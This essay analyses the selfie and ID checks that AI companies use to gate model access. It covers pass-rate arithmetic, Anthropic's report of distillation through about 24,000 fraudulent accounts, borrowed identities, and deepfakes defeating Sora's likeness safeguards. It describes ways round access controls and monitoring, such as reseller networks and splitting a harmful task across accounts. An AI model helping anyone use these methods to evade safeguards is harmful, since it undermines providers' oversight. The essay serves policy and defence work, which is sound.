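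If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of passing, an attacker has an even chance of success after 14 tries and a 90% chance after 45. Limiting attempts per account doesn't prevent this if the attacker can open another account. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, says in the company's report on selfie fraud in the first half of the year that some fraud rings launch hundreds of thousands of attacks and hope that something slips through (Persona (2026)). At a 5% pass rate, 100,000 independent attempts would produce about 5,000 verified accounts. A service therefore also needs limits per device, per document and per face.

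Limits on verifications per ID are especially useful against large networks. Under OpenAI's 2025 limit of about four verifications a year per ID, an operator who wanted 20,000 verified accounts within a year needed at least 5,000 IDs. The current limit of one per person raises that to 20,000. If the operator relied on fakes with a 5% chance of passing and could try each ID only once, they would need about 400,000. With three independent tries per ID, they would need about 140,000.

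The limit has to apply to the person as well as the document, or somebody with a passport and a driving licence could verify twice. To enforce it, the service must store names or faces and compare them across accounts.

### Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts

Networks of 20,000 accounts exist. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It accused them of distillation, or training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

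That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts at internet addresses, request data, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

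Anthropic introduced its selfie checks in April, two months after this disclosure, so none of the 24,000 accounts had beaten one. The number therefore can't show whether the checks work. To find out, Anthropic would have to count fraudulent accounts the same way before and after April, and even then it would miss the ones it never detected.

The purpose of the accounts is also disputed. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Anthropic and the White House misread the resale market as a tool of a few AI laboratories, when its customers also include students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. Anthropic's description of mixed traffic is consistent with that argument. Anthropic's evidence that the three developers took part is separate, and includes request data that it says it traced to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

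### Borrowed identities

Qian reports that resellers of Claude access have recruited real people to pass identity checks on their behalf. The evidence is fairly weak, since Qian attributes the claim in a footnote to informal conversations and desk research. Antipov's newer report, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026), repeats a viral social media post that makes a similar claim, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the deals it describes went through. The practice plausibly exists, but its scale is unknown.

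Persona's data give some indirect support. Among more than 27 million selfies that failed its checks for fraud-related reasons, 10.3% were injected recordings without AI-generated content, and 3.5% were injected images with AI-generated content. Injection attacks thus used footage of real people almost three times as often as AI-made faces. Tang says many of these recordings come from people who were tricked into sharing a selfie, or who took money without fully understanding what was happening.

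Like other field figures, Persona's cover only failed attempts, so they give no pass rate. They also combine all of its customers, each of which sets its own threshold and retry limit. If synthetic faces pass more often than real footage, their share of the failures understates their share of the attacks.

Borrowed identities change the earlier arithmetic a lot. Keep the million applicants and the 10,000 fraudulent ones, but suppose that half of the latter hire a real person with a real ID, who passes as often as any genuine user:

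| Type of fraud | Applicants | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| False face | 5,000 | 250 |
| Borrowed identity | 5,000 | 4,900 |

The share of passes that are fraudulent rises from 0.05% to 0.53%, and about 95% of those use borrowed identities. A perfect liveness detector would remove the 250 fakes but leave the 4,900 borrowed identities. To get 20,000 accounts, the network would need about 20,400 willing people, compared with 400,000 IDs if it used fakes.

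Finding 20,000 willing people is still hard, and each has to be paid or deceived. So the check may reduce fraud even when it can't detect the fraud that remains.

### Synthetic faces at AI companies

No public case appears to show a synthetic face passing the check that an AI company uses to grant or restore access to its models. Two tests by Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, come close.

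TIME reports that Reality Defender used public footage of chief executives and entertainers to get past the safeguards in OpenAI's video-generating app, Sora, and succeeded with every person it tried to impersonate. Reality Defender's chief executive, Ben Colman, says the tools were easy to obtain and use. OpenAI describes the researchers' system as sophisticated and says it keeps strengthening Sora. The safeguards were meant to protect people's likenesses in videos, not to control access to a restricted model.

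The other test concerned Google's selfie-video backup for personal accounts. According to ID Tech Wire's *Reality Defender Enrolls Synthetic Face in Google Selfie Sign-In Test*, Reality Defender made only two attempts, too few to estimate a general success rate. Enrolling a face that belongs to nobody is also easier than matching the portrait on somebody's ID. Both tests are good evidence that a large technology company can release a face check that current fakes defeat. They are weaker evidence about Persona's checks, which also require a physical document.

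The absence of a public case isn't very reassuring either, because someone who passed with a synthetic face would have little reason to announce it, and the AI company might never find out. Antipov reports that users of Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of AI-made documents. This suggests that forging the ID may be a bigger obstacle than forging the face, though complaints on forums come mostly from people who failed.

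### Other evidence a provider could use

Reading a passport's chip would help most against forged documents, because a forger can't produce the issuing state's signature. As long as the state's keys are safe, a signature check should accept almost no forgeries, whereas NIST allows one in ten. Zyphe, a vendor, recommends reading the chip wherever a document has one and tying the liveness check to that reading. The service would then compare the live face with a state-signed portrait in the same session.

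Chip reading does not stop the use of borrowed identities, because the hired person presents a real passport. It also needs a suitable phone and usually an app, and many driving licences have no chip, so a service that required chips would exclude more honest users than one that accepted photographs. A reasonable compromise is to require the chip only for the riskiest capabilities.

A digital credential, such as a mobile driving licence, applies the same idea to an ID stored on a phone. In April 2025, after demonstrating a passport image made with ChatGPT, an engineer named Musielak argued that digitally verified identity, such as the EU's wallets, was the only viable way forward. Others copied the demonstration with different documents, and ChatGPT soon began refusing such requests, according to Biometric Update. These refusals don't solve the problem, since other image generators exist.

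Biometric Update reports that Persona can already verify people through mobile driving licences and EU wallets. Anthropic and OpenAI reject digital IDs, but they could reasonably accept them by checking the issuer's signature. A well-designed signed credential can also protect Ruta's privacy by letting her prove her nationality without revealing her address or sending a picture of her passport.

However, somebody has to check who Ruta is before issuing the credential. The French and German cybersecurity agencies wrote their 2025 guidance for this step, including remote checks with a selfie. Credentials move the selfie check to an issuer that can do it once and carefully, but a mistake by that issuer affects every service that trusts the credential.

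Passkeys, which OpenAI already requires from individual members of its cybersecurity programme, protect a verified account from theft. They don't stop Ruta from lending the account, because she can hand over the physical key too. Occasionally asking for a new selfie and comparing it with the original would make lending harder. Someone paid to lend their identity would have to remain available for later checks, which would make borrowed identities more expensive. But if each check wrongly rejected 2% of honest users, four checks a year would reject nearly 8% of them at least once.

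Antipov reports that in September Persona introduced a way to reanalyse suspicious checks after they finish. This could help find a group of accounts that each looked innocent individually. It is not known whether Anthropic uses it.

A provider can learn more about a company from its ownership records than from a selfie. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that businesses from restricted regions, including China, kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. According to Qian, Anthropic now excludes any organisation that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. A provider can look up a firm by its registration number, but some public registers don't show the ultimate owner, so the provider may also need shareholder documents.

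Usage monitoring is the only one of these methods that covers what people do with their access. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign in progress, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Monitoring works well here because distillation requires volume, and tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts look suspicious even if each prompt looks harmless.

Qian argues that resellers undermine monitoring, because the provider sees the reseller's address, not the user's, and a banned reseller can return within hours. Users could also spread a harmful task over several accounts so that each request looks innocent. This objection is strongest for rare, dangerous requests, which leave no large pattern to find. It is weaker for distillation, where Anthropic found the networks, though only after millions of exchanges.

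Monitoring and identity checks are more useful together. If monitoring finds one abusive account, the verified document, device and face may lead to other accounts. With borrowed identities, the document will differ each time, but the phone or payment method may stay the same.

### The case for checks

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives perhaps the clearest argument for identity checks at AI companies. A vaccine researcher and somebody planning an outbreak may ask about viruses in identical words, and requests to find software flaws pose the same problem. A system can try to guess the user's purpose from the rest of the conversation, but users can invent that context too. Facts about the user that are hard to fake would allow a better decision about whether to answer.

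Wybitul proposes that the provider sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require a different kind of verification for each. An ID check might be enough for moderately risky material, while the riskiest would need evidence such as a biosafety certificate. The ID check would have a one-time cost of under $2 per user. Wybitul sees its main benefits as deterrence and an audit trail that would let investigators find out afterwards who asked for what.

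At $2 each, checking the million applicants from the earlier example would cost $2 million. If all 10,000 attackers used false faces, the check would stop 9,500 of them, at about $210 each. If half used borrowed identities, it would stop about 4,850, at about $410 each. Those amounts are small compared with the harm a serious cyberattack can do. But they don't account for the harm to honest users, about two of whom the check would wrongly reject for every attacker it stopped in the first case and about four in the second.

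Wybitul also estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, close to the roughly 0.5% that existing safety classifiers wrongly refuse. But the share of users affected could be much larger. If each of a user's queries independently had a 0.85% chance of triggering a check, 57% of users would face one within 100 queries. The true figure is probably far lower because biologists and students ask most of these questions, but a provider should measure it before relying on the 0.85%.

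The argument is strongest for requests that models now refuse. A provider can limit verification to these requests, so honest users gain an option and lose nothing. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer, provided that verification deters the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

Borrowed identities matter most under that condition. An attacker who beats a check on something that used to be open to everyone is no better off than before, but one who beats a check that unlocks something the model used to refuse to everyone gains a new capability. The 5,150 fraudulent passes in the borrowed-identity example would be tolerable in the first case and possibly disastrous in the second. For the most dangerous capabilities, a provider therefore needs more than an ID and a selfie, such as evidence from an employer and limits on what each account can do. Wybitul's own scheme and the companies' upper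 tiers both require more.

### The case against, and replies

The most common objection is about privacy. When OpenAI introduced its check in 2025, developers complained on the company's forum, in a thread titled *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, that a vendor would hold their biometric data, which could be stolen in a hack or sold in a bankruptcy. The loss would be permanent, as with stolen iris codes. SC Media notes that Persona's data retention policies had drawn criticism before Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect.

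Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are, doesn't train models on it, and limits by contract what its vendors may do with it. These promises reduce the risk of misuse by the company and its vendors, but they can't rule out a breach or a court order. Deleting the images soon after the check would help more, but it would also weaken the audit trail and make it harder to find one face behind several accounts. The provider has to weigh privacy against these uses when it decides how long to keep the images.

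A verified account also ties a real name to everything its owner asks, which may include questions about illness or politics. Wybitul accepts that this risks surveillance and recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools that summarise usage without exposing individual conversations. Digital credentials that confirm a single fact would be a stronger remedy, as would an anonymous proof that the user is a unique person, which World ID offers. With an anonymous proof, though, investigators would have no name to follow up.

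Checks also exclude people who have no current ID or no phone with a camera, and people who get stuck in the process. Several developers in the OpenAI thread said that their first attempt failed because of a blurry photo or an expired session, and that their links then no longer worked. Users can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to liveness, though these accounts don't establish how common the problem was.

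Passing an identity check may not be enough to keep an account. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes complaints from Russian passport holders whose accounts Anthropic suspended after they had verified their identities. One was a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. People in Georgia and Armenia reported similar suspensions. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension. One user shared a message attributing the suspension to signals of policy violations, but its authenticity is unconfirmed.

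A provider that treated a passport as evidence of where somebody lives would wrongly exclude many emigrants. In principle, it could easily fix this by publishing which documents it accepts for which purpose, stating the reason for a suspension, and having a person review appeals. Wybitul similarly proposes manual approval for legitimate researchers whose countries don't issue the required certificates.

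Another objection is that determined users will go elsewhere. Qian argues that each new control, from regional blocks to selfies, has produced a market for getting around it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* says the research suggests that these markets grew and unauthorised access did not fall. That conclusion is too strong, because Qian doesn't measure unauthorised access before and after each control. Qian does say that blocking raises the cost of access, which is what supporters of checks want.

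Borrowed identities also put the people who supply them at risk. Qian warns that criminals could reuse these people's faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that the suppliers, not the resellers, may face the legal consequences. The audit trail is also less useful, because investigators who follow it may find somebody who sold a selfie without understanding why anyone wanted it. AI companies can't easily prevent this, but they can avoid treating a verified name as proof of guilt.

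Users who fail a check can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. The best of these are only some months behind the leading closed models, so checks that restrict abilities open models already have protect little and mostly inconvenience honest users. Checks can still be worthwhile for the few abilities that only the leading models have, since a delay of several months gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Providers would have to keep reviewing which abilities those are and drop the check for each one once open models catch up.
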